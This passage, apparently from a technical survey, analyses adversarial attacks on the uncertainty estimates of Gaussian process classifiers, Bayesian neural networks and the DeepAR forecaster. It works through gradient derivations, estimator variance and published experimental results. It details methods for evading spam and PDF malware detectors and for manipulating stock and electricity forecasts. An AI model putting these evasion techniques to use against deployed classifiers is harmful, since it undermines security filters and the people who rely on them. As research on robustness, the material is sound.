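An attack on the uncertainty needs the variance as well. With the cumulative normal function, the full gradient is

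$$\nabla p=\phi(z)\left(\frac{\nabla\mu}{\sqrt{1+v}}-\frac{\mu\,\nabla v}{2(1+v)^{3/2}}\right),$$

where $\phi$ is the normal density. At an input of 1.15 in the example, the mean rises to the right with a slope of 0.07, but the variance rises with a slope of 0.28, and the probability falls. Someone who followed the mean to raise the confidence would lower it there.

### Signed steps on the latent mean

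Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues built two attacks that use $\nabla\mu$. GPFGS is FGSM for Gaussian processes and adds $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\mu)$ to the input. GPJM changes one feature at a time, always the one with the largest derivative, until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Successful GPJM attacks changed 1.5 to 6.9 features on average, depending on the task.

The experiments used four two-class tasks: telling the digit 3 from 8, telling 1 from 9, finding spam among emails described by 57 features, and finding malware among PDF files described by 1,223 yes-or-no features. The table gives the percentage of inputs still classified correctly after a signed step, with an ordinary neural network under FGSM for comparison.

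| Task | Gaussian process, unaltered | Gaussian process, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Gaussian process, $\epsilon=0.4$ | Network, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Network, $\epsilon=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 8 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 50.4 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 or 9 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 0.2 |
| PDF malware | 99.2 | 98.8 | 94.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Spam | 92.7 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

The attack could explain much of why the Gaussian process looks far more robust than the network. As printed, GPFGS always adds the sign of the gradient, which raises the score for inputs of either class. That would fool the model on one class and make it more certain about the other. On the digits 1 and 9, accuracy was 51.0% at both 0.2 and 0.4, and several other classifiers scored exactly 51.0% on the same altered images, as would be expected if the attack had pushed every image towards the same class. Subtracting the step for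 inputs with a positive score would fix the attack.

For the digits 3 and 8, the latent mean had an average size of only $1.2\times10^{-8}$ even on unaltered test images. The classifier got 94.4% right because the sign was usually correct, but its probabilities must have been almost exactly 0.5, so the 0.9 rule would have rejected nearly everything. At $\epsilon=0.4$ the average size fell to about $10^{-20}$. For the PDF files it fell from 0.31 to about $10^{-41}$. Accuracy on the PDF files stayed at 94.6%, but 92.5% of the files in the dataset are harmless, so a model that called every file harmless would do about as well.

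Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues also tried rejecting inputs whose latent mean or variance fell outside the middle 95% of values for ordinary test data. On spam, this caught every email that GPFGS altered by 0.2 or more, but none of the emails from a Carlini and Wagner attack on a neural network that imitated another Gaussian process model. Those emails cut the classifier's accuracy to 62.2%. None of these attacks tried to control the uncertainty.

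### Demanding high confidence and low uncertainty

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, did try. Their attack looks for the smallest change that satisfies two constraints:

$$\min_\delta \lVert\delta\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad \mathrm{unc}(x+\delta)\le \mathrm{unc}(x).$$

The confidence is the probability of the wrong class, and the uncertainty must not exceed its value on the original input. The resulting inputs are called high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples.

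The second constraint isn't redundant. With the cumulative normal function, a mean of 3 with a variance of 2 and a mean of 1.7 with zero variance both give a probability of 0.96. A defender who checked only the probability would treat the two alike, but one who also checked the variance could catch the first.

They trained Gaussian process classifiers on 750 examples each, for detecting spam and for telling apart the digits 1 and 9, the digits 3 and 8, and two pairs of Fashion-MNIST classes (trousers and ankle boots, sandals and sneakers). Every attack changed the label. The confidence often stopped at about 0.948, just below the required 0.95, so the reported 100% success rate includes some near misses.

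The constraint on uncertainty barely increased how much the attacker had to change the inputs. On the digits 3 and 8, the average change per feature was 0.030 with the constraint and 0.029 without it. On 1 and 9, it was 0.053 in both cases. The size of the change varied much more between tasks, from 0.008 for spam to 0.194 for trousers and ankle boots, where the images changed a lot.

### A smooth substitute for a Bayesian network

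Their real target was the uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks. They cite Smith and Gal's finding that this uncertainty is highly non-smooth, so following its gradient might not produce a useful attack. Because a Gaussian process varies more smoothly with the input, they solved the problem on a Gaussian process and gave the altered inputs to a Bayesian network, hoping that the two models had learned similar features.

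The HCLU examples transferred fairly well to the Bayesian network. Its accuracy fell on every task, and it gave many of its wrong answers with high confidence and low variance, while it was less confident on some of the inputs it still got right. For comparison, the network was also tested on images from Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary network. It classified more of these correctly and was usually less certain when it was wrong.

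These results are good evidence that uncertainty estimates can fail against an attacker with no access to the model. They show less clearly that the substitute was necessary, because the paper didn't compare it with a direct attack on the Bayesian network's uncertainty. Later attacks by Feng and colleagues lowered such networks' entropy directly. The comparison with Carlini and Wagner's attack also doesn't hold the size of the change fixed, so larger changes may account for some of the HCLU attack's advantage.

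### A Gaussian process on top of a deep network

A Gaussian process on raw pixels is a poor image classifier because two pictures of the same object can differ at nearly every pixel. Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, instead applied one to the features of a convolutional network, with one latent score per class, and trained the two together. They approximated the training set with a small set of inducing points to keep the computation manageable. The chain rule gives the gradient of the class probabilities with respect to the pixels, through the latent means and variances and then the features.

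Their output function looks like an obstacle because it contains an argmax. Called the robustmax, it gives probability $1-\beta$ to the class with the highest latent score and splits $\beta$ among the others. But the latent scores are random, so the model reports an average over them, and this average depends on the chance that each class comes out on top:

$$P_c=\int\mathcal{N}(f;\mu_c,v_c)\prod_{j\neq c}\Phi\left(\frac{f-\mu_j}{\sqrt{v_j}}\right)df .$$

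This is smooth in every mean and variance. Bradshaw and colleagues evaluate it with Gaussian quadrature, which replaces a one-dimensional integral with a weighted sum over a few chosen points. If they had applied the argmax to random draws instead, the gradient would again have been zero.

Bradshaw and colleagues attacked the model with FGSM and with Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, FGSM raised the model's error much more slowly than an ordinary network's. Carlini and Wagner's attack failed to find a misclassified image in 381 of 1,000 cases on MNIST and 207 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10, but never failed against the ordinary networks. Bradshaw and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but warn that they used the attack's default settings and that tuning might make it stronger.

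One result on MNIST suggests that the gradient was part of the problem. The model made more errors on FGSM images designed for the ordinary network than on those designed for itself. An attacker with full access should do at least as well as one who uses images made for another model, so the model's own gradient was a poor guide.

The other detail is that the robustmax puts a floor under every class's probability, about 0.0001 with ten classes and $\beta=0.001$. Carlini and Wagner's attack needs logits, which this model doesn't have, so Bradshaw and colleagues computed them from the probabilities as if a softmax had produced them. Suppose a class trails the leader by six standard deviations. Its chance of ranking first is about $10^{-9}$, far below the floor, so the slope of its log-probability is about 0.00005 instead of 6 without the floor. Because this attack weighs the slope against a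 penalty on the size of the change, the floor could explain some of the failures.

### Where the gradient disappears

In the two-point example, an attacker starts at 2 and wants the label $-1$. The slope of the mean is $-0.66$, so the attacker moves right to lower the score. At 3 the score is 0.16, and further right it approaches zero without turning negative. The other class lies to the left, but the score rises to a peak before it falls in that direction. The same steps to the right still succeed as an underconfidence attack, because the class probability falls from 0.71 at 2 to 0.54 at 3.

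Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same behaviour in support vector machines, whose score is also a weighted sum of kernel values. They trained two models on the same two-feature data, one with a kernel ten times narrower than the other's, and both classified all the test data correctly. Attacks that crossed the wide-kernel model's boundary either moved away from the narrow-kernel model's boundary or took many more steps to reach it. This can happen because an input can become less similar to its own class without becoming more similar to another.

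Images make this worse because small changes to many pixels add up to a large distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.4 moves it a distance of 11.2. With a lengthscale of 1, the kernel value between the old and the new image is about $10^{-27}$. As in DUQ, the kernel value eventually rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, here at roughly 14 lengthscales. The gradient is then zero too, so even signed steps stop.

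In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) let their classifiers refuse any input with a latent mean of zero. On Drebin, a set of Android apps that includes malware, this reduced accuracy with a short lengthscale from 94% to 54.4%, because the model had been giving those inputs a default class that was often right by chance. They also found that changing the lengthscale mostly changed which attacks worked. Short lengthscales did better against one-step attacks, which overshoot into regions with no data, while long ones did better against carefully optimised attacks.

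Attackers have several ways around the flat regions. Han and Rubinstein follow the gradient of the ratio of two class scores. This ratio can shift towards the other class even while both scores fall. The method works only with more than two classes, because with two, each score is the negative of the other and the ratio is constant. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) adds a term that pulls the input towards regions with many examples of the desired class. Without this term, gradient descent on a neural network's score could not start for many malicious samples.

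Taking the logarithm, which keeps DUQ's gradient from vanishing, also works for a sum of kernel values. Let $T$ be the training points whose weights $a_i$ favour the desired class. Then

$$\nabla\log\sum_{i\in T}|a_i|\,k(x,x_i)=\sum_{i\in T}w_i\,\frac{x_i-x}{\ell^2},$$

where $w_i$ is each point's share of the sum. The shares add up to 1 however small the kernel values are, so the gradient doesn't fade with distance, provided the code computes the logarithm without first rounding the kernel values to zero. In the example it points left from 2, towards the other class. This surrogate ignores the original class, so the attacker should switch to the true score once that has a usable slope.

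Some kernel classifiers may be robust despite these failures. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues attacked kernel classifiers with a version of PGD that adapts its step size. They found these classifiers consistently more robust than neural networks without adversarial training, by up to 40 percentage points in some multiclass tasks. To check for gradient masking, they added an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at randomly altered inputs. This can catch a broken gradient calculation, but it fails where the score is flat, because the differences between outputs vanish too. Starting the attack from images of the other class would test for flat regions, and bounds such as those in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) don't require a search for adversarial examples.

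## Forecasts and regression: differentiating through sampled outputs

A Gaussian process classifier has formulas for the mean and variance of its score, which an attacker can differentiate without sampling. A model that forecasts several steps ahead usually has no such formulas, so it samples random futures and reports averages over them. Changing the input changes the distribution these futures come from, so the attacker can't hold the sampled futures fixed, as they could with dropout masks.

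### A forecaster that reads its own samples

Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, attacked forecasters of this kind. Their main example is DeepAR, which Amazon includes in its SageMaker toolkit. The model reads past values, such as hourly electricity use, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from one time step to the next. From the hidden state $h_i$ it computes a mean and a standard deviation, draws the next value, and feeds that value back in:

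$$y_i\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(h_i),\sigma(h_i)^2\big),\qquad h_{i+1}=h(h_i,y_i).$$

To forecast a day, the program draws 24 hourly values in sequence to get one possible future, then starts again to get another. Each value is normally distributed given the ones before it. The 24th value on its own generally is not, because the network transforms each draw before making the next, and its distribution has no known formula. The model therefore estimates the expected value of a statistic $\chi(y)$ by averaging it over $L$ sampled futures. Using $\chi(y)=y_h$ gives an estimate of the mean at step $h$, and using $\chi(y)=y_h^2$ as well gives an estimate of the variance.

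The attacker can't reuse the training code to compute a gradient through the samples. Engineers never need that gradient in training because they can feed the network the true next value instead of a sampled one.

A two-step forecaster shows how treating a sampled output as a constant gives the wrong gradient. Let the input be $x$, the first value $y_1=2x+\eta_1$ and the second $y_2=3y_1+\eta_2$, where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are standard normal noise. The average of $y_2$ is $6x$, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is 6. A program that draws $y_1$, stores it as a plain number and then differentiates $3y_1$ gets 0. In an LSTM, the hidden state also carries the input forward directly, so the same mistake gives an incomplete but nonzero gradient, which is much harder to notice.

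### Two ways to differentiate the average

Let $q(y;x)$ be the density of a whole future given the input. The score-function estimator differentiates this density and leaves $\chi$ alone. Since $\nabla\log q=\nabla q/q$,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E[\chi(y)]=\int\chi(y)\,\nabla_x q(y;x)\,dy=\int\chi(y)\,q(y;x)\,\nabla_x\log q(y;x)\,dy=\mathbb E\big[\chi(y)\,\nabla_x\log q(y;x)\big].$$

The attacker draws $L$ futures, multiplies each future's statistic by the gradient of that future's log-density, and averages the products. For the forecaster, $\log q$ is a sum of normal log-densities, one per step. The attacker holds the drawn values fixed and differentiates only the means and standard deviations. If the statistic depends directly on the input, as a return measured against the last known price does, the gradient also includes the term $\mathbb E[\nabla_x\chi]$.

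The reparametrisation trick changes how the program draws. It takes standard normal noise $\eta_i$ and computes

$$y_i=\mu(h_i)+\eta_i\,\sigma(h_i).$$

The values have the same distribution as before, but the noise no longer depends on the input. The whole future becomes a function $g(x,\eta)$, and the derivative can move inside the average:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E[\chi(y)]=\mathbb E_\eta\big[\nabla_x\,\chi(g(x,\eta))\big].$$

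Backpropagation now runs through every step, including the values the model feeds back to itself. In the two-step example, every sample gives a derivative of exactly 6. The rewriting works for any distribution produced by shifting and scaling a fixed one, such as the Laplace and the logistic. Attackers also use it on class scores drawn from a Gaussian process layer.

### How noisy each estimator is

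In the earlier example, $y$ is normal with mean $t$ and variance 1, and the statistic is $y^2$, so the true gradient is $2t$.

With the reparametrisation trick, $y=t+\eta$ and one sample of the gradient is $2(t+\eta)$. This has mean $2t$ and variance 4. For the score function, $\nabla_t\log q=y-t=\eta$, so one sample is $(t+\eta)^2\eta$. At $t=1$ the average of its square is

$$\mathbb E\big[\eta^2(1+\eta)^4\big]=1+6\cdot 3+15=34,$$

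where 1, 3 and 15 are the averages of $\eta^2$, $\eta^4$ and $\eta^6$ and the odd powers average to zero. Subtracting the square of the mean, 4, leaves a variance of 30.

The gap widens as $t$ grows. The variance of the score-function sample is $t^4+14t^2+15$, or 11,415 at $t=10$, while the variance of the reparametrised sample is 4 for every $t$. The effect on signed steps is worse than the variances suggest, because a single score-function sample has the wrong sign half the time. Its sign is the sign of $\eta$, since $(t+\eta)^2$ is never negative. At $t=1$, the reparametrised sample has the wrong sign only when $\eta<-1$, which happens 16% of the time.

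Subtracting a constant from $\chi$ can lower the variance of the estimate without changing its mean, because the score $\nabla\log q$ averages to zero. Mohamed and colleagues recommend always subtracting one. In the example at $t=1$, the best constant is 4, which lowers the variance from 30 to 14.

Mohamed and colleagues also show that neither method always has the lower variance. For the statistic $\cos(10y)$ at $t=1$, a reparametrised sample has a variance of about 50 and a score-function sample about 0.5. The reparametrised sample varies more because it contains the derivative of the cosine, which reaches values ten times as large as the cosine's. An attacker could meet the same problem with a forecaster whose later values change sharply after a small change in an earlier one.

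### Steps, moving limits and mixtures

The reparametrisation trick fails completely when the statistic is a step, for the same reason that each vote in the earlier example had a derivative of zero. Let $\chi$ be 1 if $y$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, with $t=0$. The true gradient is the normal density at 1, which is 0.242, but every reparametrised sample has a derivative of 0. A score-function sample is $y$ when $y>1$ and 0 otherwise, and its average is

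$$\int_1^\infty y\,\phi(y)\,dy=\phi(1)=0.242 .$$

The estimate is correct on average, but it needs nearly 600 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the true value. The alternative is to replace the step function with a smooth curve, as attacks on votes do.

One statistic that traders use is the chance that a limit order succeeds, meaning that the price reaches a set level within ten days. A reparametrised attack on this statistic would have a zero gradient in every sampled future. Dang-Nhu and colleagues list the statistic and measure how well their model predicts it, but they report attacks only on averages of prices and of electricity use.

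A related problem arises when the user conditions the forecast on an event. Dang-Nhu and colleagues allow this by weighting each future by the probability of the event, and they differentiate the weights along with the statistic. For an event such as "the tenth value is at least 3", each weight is 0 or 1 and has no useful derivative. If $y$ is normal with mean $t$, the average of $y$ given $y>0$ has slope 0.36 at $t=0$, but the reparametrised estimate is 1, because it leaves out the effect of futures that start or stop meeting the condition as $t$ changes. The condition they tested fixes the tenth price at an exact value, so each weight is a smooth density, and the attack worked about as well as it did without a condition.

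The score-function estimator can also give the wrong gradient when a distribution's limits depend on the parameter. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of $y$ uniform between 0 and $\theta$. Its mean is $\theta/2$, with slope $\tfrac12$, but the score-function estimate averages $-\tfrac12$ because it leaves out the effect of moving the upper limit. The reparametrised draw $y=\theta u$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, gives the correct slope. The forecasters in these experiments use normal distributions, which have no such limits, so they avoid the problem.

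Dang-Nhu and colleagues name one more limit, which concerns mixtures. Some forecasters output several weighted normal distributions, for instance to represent demand that will be either low or high. To draw from a mixture, the program first picks a component, and this choice is a step function of the weights. Suppose demand is near 10 with probability $w$ and near 0 otherwise. The average is about $10w$, with a slope of about 10 in $w$, but once the program has picked a component, the drawn value doesn't depend on $w$, so its slope is 0.

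For a single number there is a way round this through the cumulative distribution $F(y;w)$. Holding $F$ constant while $w$ changes gives

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial w}=-\frac{\partial F/\partial w}{q(y;w)} .$$

In the example, this derivative averages to 10, the correct value. But if both components have variance 1 and equal weight, a draw halfway between them has a derivative of about 670,000, because the density there is so small. An attacker might do better to use the score function for the choice of component and the reparametrisation trick for the draw within that component.

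### Stock prices and electricity use

Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared the two estimators in an attack that pushes the average of a statistic towards a target $t$. They minimise

$$\lVert\delta\rVert+c\cdot\text{distance}\big(\mathbb E[\chi(y)],\,t\big)$$

for a range of constants $c$, and keep the best result whose change $\delta$ stays within the perturbation radius $\epsilon$. Each gradient uses 50 sampled futures. With 1,000 steps and nine values of $c$, the attack on one stock's price history needs 450,000 futures.

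The stock data are daily prices of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2000. The model reads 241 prices and forecasts the next 10. Dang-Nhu and colleagues measure each change relative to the price, so a radius of 0.016 lets the attacker change one price by 1.6% or a hundred prices by 0.16% each.

In the first task, the model labels a stock "buy" if the 95% confidence interval for its expected return lies above a threshold, "sell" if it lies below, and "uncertain" otherwise. The attack tries to give every stock a "buy" or "sell" label that it didn't have before. At a radius of 0.1, attacks using the reparametrisation trick succeeded in 16% more cases than those using the score function. The confidence interval measures the error of the Monte Carlo average, not how widely the price may vary, and it shrinks as the program draws more samples.

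The second task is a trading strategy that buys the ten stocks with the highest predicted return and sells the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, it earned about 9.6 for every 1,000 invested over ten days. Reparametrised attacks with a radius of 0.016 turned this into a loss. The attacker is stronger than any real one because the target for each stock depends on its actual future return, and the attacker can alter the recorded history of every stock.

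For electricity, the model reads 168 hourly measurements and forecasts the next 24. The attacks aimed to halve the forecast for hour 18 or raise it by half. At a radius of 1.0, reparametrised attacks lowered the forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test series, and score-function attacks were less effective. If the distance is relative to typical consumption, that radius allows a change of about 8% in each of the 168 measurements when spread evenly. The altered forecasts often follow the original for the first few hours and then drop away, as expected when each lowered value feeds into the next.

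The score-function estimator might have done better if implemented more carefully. The version that Dang-Nhu and colleagues print does not subtract a constant from the statistic, which greatly increases the variance when the statistic is far from zero. If consumption averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the gradient with respect to the mean has a variance of 102 per sample. Subtracting 100 lowers it to 2, while the reparametrised gradient has zero variance. The printed estimator also includes the scores of the six hours after hour 18, which only add noise. Stock returns average close to zero, so subtracting a constant would change little, and the reparametrisation trick did better there too. Its advantage is therefore probably real, but the electricity comparison may overstate it.

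All these attacks are designed to shift an average, not to narrow or widen the forecast. An attacker could change the forecast's width by using the gradient of the variance of the reparametrised futures, since $\mathbb E[y^2]-\mathbb E[y]^2$ contains only averages that the method can already differentiate.

### A product of two averages

In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attack the spread of the predictive distribution. Their models are Bayesian, so the program samples in two steps, first drawing weights $\gamma$ from the posterior and then an outcome $y$ from $\pi(y\mid x,\gamma)$. They write that the attacker needs only samples from the predictive distribution, so the posterior needn't have a formula. But their gradients also contain the derivative of $\log\pi(y\mid x,\gamma)$ for each draw, so the attacker still needs access to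 the inside of the network.

Their first attack moves an average $\mu(x)=\mathbb E[g(x,y)]$ to a target $G^*$ by minimising the squared distance, and uses the score function to differentiate the average. For a single number, the gradient is

$$2\big(\mu(x)-G^*\big)\,\nabla\mu(x).$$

This is a product of two averages. The attacker can estimate each one without bias, but the product of the estimates is unbiased only if they are uncorrelated, so Arce and colleagues draw separate samples for the two factors.

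Suppose again that $y$ is normal with mean $t$ and variance 1, and that the attacker wants the mean to be 3. The true gradient is $2(t-3)$. If the attacker uses the same $N$ samples for both factors, the estimate averages $2(t-3)+2t/N$. With ten samples, the estimate averages 0.6 at $t=3$, where the true gradient is zero, and the attack settles at about $t=2.73$. More steps don't help, because every step has the same bias. Using separate samples for the two factors removes the bias. The reparametrisation trick also removes it in this example, because the second factor is then exactly 1.

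### Steering the whole distribution

The other attack changes the whole predictive distribution. The attacker picks a target distribution $\pi_A(y)$, for example one with the same mean as the original and four times the variance, and minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it to the model's own distribution. The KL divergence is the average, under $\pi_A$, of $\log\pi_A(y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)$. Only the last term depends on the input, so the attacker minimises

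$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_A}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

For a classifier, this objective covers two attacks from earlier sections. If the target puts all its probability on one class, the objective is the cross-entropy of the averaged prediction, which the stabilising attack minimises. If the target is uniform, it is the loss that Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues used to raise the entropy.

The gradient contains a ratio:

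$$-\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_A}\left[\frac{\mathbb E_\gamma[\nabla_x\pi(y\mid x,\gamma)]}{\mathbb E_\gamma[\pi(y\mid x,\gamma)]}\right].$$

Replacing both inner averages with sample averages gives a biased result, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. Suppose half the posterior gives an outcome probability 0.9 and the other half gives it 0.1. Let a small change to the input lower the log-odds at a rate of 2 in the first half and raise them at a rate of 1 in the second. The probabilities then change at rates of $-0.18$ and $0.09$. The correct ratio is $-0.045/0.5=-0.09$. Sample averages give the following ratios on average:

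| Posterior samples in each ratio | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −0.01 |
| 8 | −0.06 |
| 16 | −0.08 |
| Unlimited | −0.09 |

With only one or two samples, the estimated gradient points in the wrong direction. The one-sample ratio is the gradient of that sample's own log-probability, so the attacker again optimises the average of the per-sample losses instead of the loss of the averaged probability. Averaging many one-sample ratios does not correct this, and the result is still 0.35 after a million of them.

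If the defender uses a fixed collection of, say, 250 stored networks, the attacker can average over all of them and get the exact ratio. The bias matters when the model draws new weights each time or when the attacker can compute only a few samples.

### Removing the bias with random sample sizes

Arce and colleagues remove the bias with multi-level Monte Carlo, which they take from *Unbiased MLMC stochastic gradient-based optimization of Bayesian experimental designs* (Goda, Hironaka and colleagues, 2020). That paper is about choosing experiments that give the most information about an unknown quantity, a problem whose gradient contains the same kind of ratio.

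Let $r_M$ be the ratio from $M$ samples. The correct value is the average of $r_1$ plus all the corrections from doubling the sample size:

$$\mathbb E[r_1]+\mathbb E[r_2-r_1]+\mathbb E[r_4-r_2]+\cdots$$

In the example the terms are $0.35$, $-0.22$, $-0.14$, $-0.05$, $-0.02$ and so on, and they add up to $-0.09$. Nobody can compute infinitely many terms, but an attacker can pick one at random and weight it so that the average comes out right:

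1. Choose a level $\ell=0,1,2,\dots$ with probability $\omega_\ell$.
2. Draw $2^\ell$ posterior samples and compute the ratio from all of them.
3. If $\ell>0$, split the samples into halves, compute the ratio from each half, and subtract the average of these two ratios.
4. Divide the result by $\omega_\ell$.

At level 1 in the example, the two samples have an even chance of coming from different halves of the posterior. If they do, the joint ratio is $-0.09$ and the separate ratios are $-0.2$ and $0.9$, so the correction is $-0.44$. If they come from the same half, the correction is 0. The average correction is $-0.22$, as required.

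The probabilities have to balance the average number of samples against the variance. Let $\omega_\ell$ be proportional to $2^{-\tau\ell}$. Level $\ell$ uses $2^\ell$ samples, so the average number of samples is finite only if $\tau>1$. If the average squared correction shrinks like $2^{-\beta\ell}$, the variance is finite only if $\tau<\beta$. The attacker therefore needs $1<\tau<\beta$.

This is why the third step uses both halves. Subtracting the ratio computed from only one half would also be correct on average, but Goda and colleagues expect that $\beta$ would then be no better than 1, so no value of $\tau$ would work. With both halves, the sampling errors largely cancel because the average over all the samples equals the mean of the two halves' averages. Only squared errors remain, so $\beta$ can reach 2.

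With $\tau=1.5$ the estimator uses 2.21 samples on average, and with $\tau=1.1$ about 8. The lower average comes with an occasional very noisy estimate. At $\tau=1.5$, the program samples level 5 about once in 280 draws, and then has to multiply the correction by 280.

Goda and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known optimum, giving every method the same total number of samples. With one sample per ratio, the search moved in the wrong direction. With larger fixed numbers, up to 64, it got closer at first but then settled at the wrong point. The multi-level version kept approaching the optimum. In a second problem, on when to take blood samples after giving a drug, they measured $\beta$ at three stages of the search and got 0.80, 1.36 and 1.47. The first value means that no choice of $\tau$ gives both finite computation and finite variance at that stage. Their proof also assumes that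 the gradient of the log-likelihood is bounded, which isn't true of normally distributed outcomes. An attacker would do well to measure $\beta$ before relying on the method.

It is unclear how much the correction improves an attack. Arce and colleagues confirmed on a linear model that their gradients are correct on average, but in their attack experiments they compared the method only with a one-step, FGSM-style attack. They didn't test an ordinary ratio with a hundred samples, which would usually have little bias.

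### Regression: the mean moves more easily than the variance

Arce and colleagues attacked Bayesian linear regression on three public datasets, on wine quality, building heating needs and California house prices. In the first attack, they tried to move the predicted mean to twice the average value in the training data. In the second, they aimed for a normal distribution with twice the mean and four times the variance of the original prediction. The table gives the remaining error for the first attack and KL divergence for the second, with the radius measured in Euclidean distance.

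| Data | Mean, no attack | Mean, $\epsilon=0.2$ | Mean, $\epsilon=0.5$ | KL, no attack | KL, $\epsilon=0.2$ | KL, $\epsilon=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 5.94 | 4.07 | 1.39 | 20.02 | 11.31 | 8.41 |
| Buildings | 5.96 | 4.94 | 3.52 | 31.51 | 24.44 | 15.84 |
| Houses | 2.27 | 0.36 | 0.025 | 4.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

They take the falling KL divergence as evidence that the attack manipulates uncertainty. The numbers don't show this. If an attacker moved a normal distribution's mean exactly to the target and left its variance alone, the remaining divergence would be

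$$\tfrac12\log\tfrac14+\tfrac42-\tfrac12=0.81 .$$

The attack on house prices stops almost exactly there, and the other two never get that low. So the attack may have moved only the mean.

If the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is known, the predictive variance of Bayesian linear regression is $x^\top\Lambda^{-1}x+\sigma^2$, where $\Lambda$ grows with the amount of training data. An attacker who changes the input $x$ can affect only the first term, which is tiny when there is plenty of data. In a synthetic test with two features and about 700 training points, the attacker would have to move the input to a distance of about 46 from the origin to quadruple the variance, while typical inputs lie within 2 or 3.

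Arce and colleagues therefore tried again with only 10 data points, but an attack with a radius of 2 still fell short of the target variance of about 4.1. By a rough calculation from the formula, the attack could have raised the variance to about 1.6 at most, so a better optimiser or a cleaner gradient would not have reached the target. They also report some success with 1,000 data points when the two features were strongly correlated, but by the same formula the variance should have risen by only about 5%.

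A Bayesian neural network was easier to attack. Arce and colleagues trained one on the wine data, with one hidden layer of three units, and again aimed to double the mean and quadruple the variance. At a radius of 0.7, both rose clearly. For one wine, the predicted probability of a quality above 7.5 rose from almost zero to over 0.9.

Some of these changes to the wine are impossible. In an example with a radius of 0.3, the attack moved one chemical measurement from 0.006 to $-0.127$. If the features run from 0 to 1, as the printed values suggest, no wine in the dataset has a negative value, and a simple range check would catch this one.

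Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge. On the wine network, attacks targeting the average worked almost as well when the attacker used a different architecture. They were weaker when the attacker had a third of the training data, and weaker still when it had only the seven least informative features. But in the synthetic linear model, an attacker with different data and a different prior never managed to raise the variance.

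### Raising and lowering entropy

Arce and colleagues used variational inference to train a small Bayesian classifier, with two hidden layers of ten units, on the MNIST digits. They tried to raise the entropy of its predictions for digits and lower it for notMNIST letters, so that entropy would no longer distinguish the two. To raise entropy with the first attack, they let $g$ be a vector with a 1 for the drawn class and 0 elsewhere. The average of $g$ is the vector of class probabilities, and they set its target to 0.1 for all ten classes. The second attack used the uniform distribution as the target for digits and a distribution with all its probability on one class as the target for letters.

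As printed, the first attack draws a random label for each set of weights. This adds noise for no benefit, because the attacker can differentiate all ten label probabilities directly. Sampling makes sense in regression, where the outcome can take any value.

Changing the digits within a Euclidean radius of 0.5 made their entropy almost useless for recognising unfamiliar images. That radius is a change of about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly over the 784 pixels. The letters' entropy was harder to lower, but it fell steadily as the radius grew, and at 0.5 the attack had nearly erased the difference in entropy between letters and unaltered digits. When the model kept only the lowest-entropy images from an even mix of digits and letters, its accuracy on them dropped sharply after the attack.

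The second attack did better than the first on digits and about the same on letters, probably because the two attacks have different objectives. When a network gives the top class a probability of 0.999, the squared distance to the uniform target has a slope of only about 0.002 with respect to that class's score, while the cross-entropy towards the same target has a slope of about 0.9. The first attack uses the squared distance, so it starts with very little gradient when predictions are confident, as they often are on digits.

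Lowering entropy was harder than raising it, which fits the way a Bayesian network averages predictions. An attacker can raise the entropy just by making the posterior samples predict different classes, even if each prediction remains confident. To lower it, the attacker has to make nearly all the samples predict the same class with confidence. But the experiment raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters, so part of the difference could come from the images. Running both attacks on the same images would separate the effect of averaging from that of the images.

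## DUE: a Gaussian process layer that is sampled at prediction time

DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) runs the network once and draws random numbers only for the class scores at the end. The Bayesian classifier that Arce and colleagues attacked draws new weights for every sample, so each sample requires a full pass through the network. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues designed DUE to overcome two limits of DUQ: its distances are not probabilities, and it cannot do regression (*Improving Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning for Classification and Regression*, 2021).

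DUE is Zeng and colleagues' main example of a model whose Monte Carlo sampling blocks the gradient. The sampling is a small obstacle, because an attacker can remove most of its noise with almost no extra computation. It is harder to explain why their attack got nearly every letter past one DUE model but few house numbers past another.

### Features, inducing points and sampled scores

DUE puts a Gaussian process on the features of a deep network, as Bradshaw and colleagues had done. This combination, known as deep kernel learning, has a weakness that van Amersfoort and colleagues call feature collapse. A network trained only to separate its classes may give an unfamiliar image almost the same features as a familiar one, and the Gaussian process then cannot tell them apart. In their two-dimensional example, the network maps a point far from both classes onto one of them in feature space.

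To limit this, they want the feature extractor $f_\theta$ to be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for any two images

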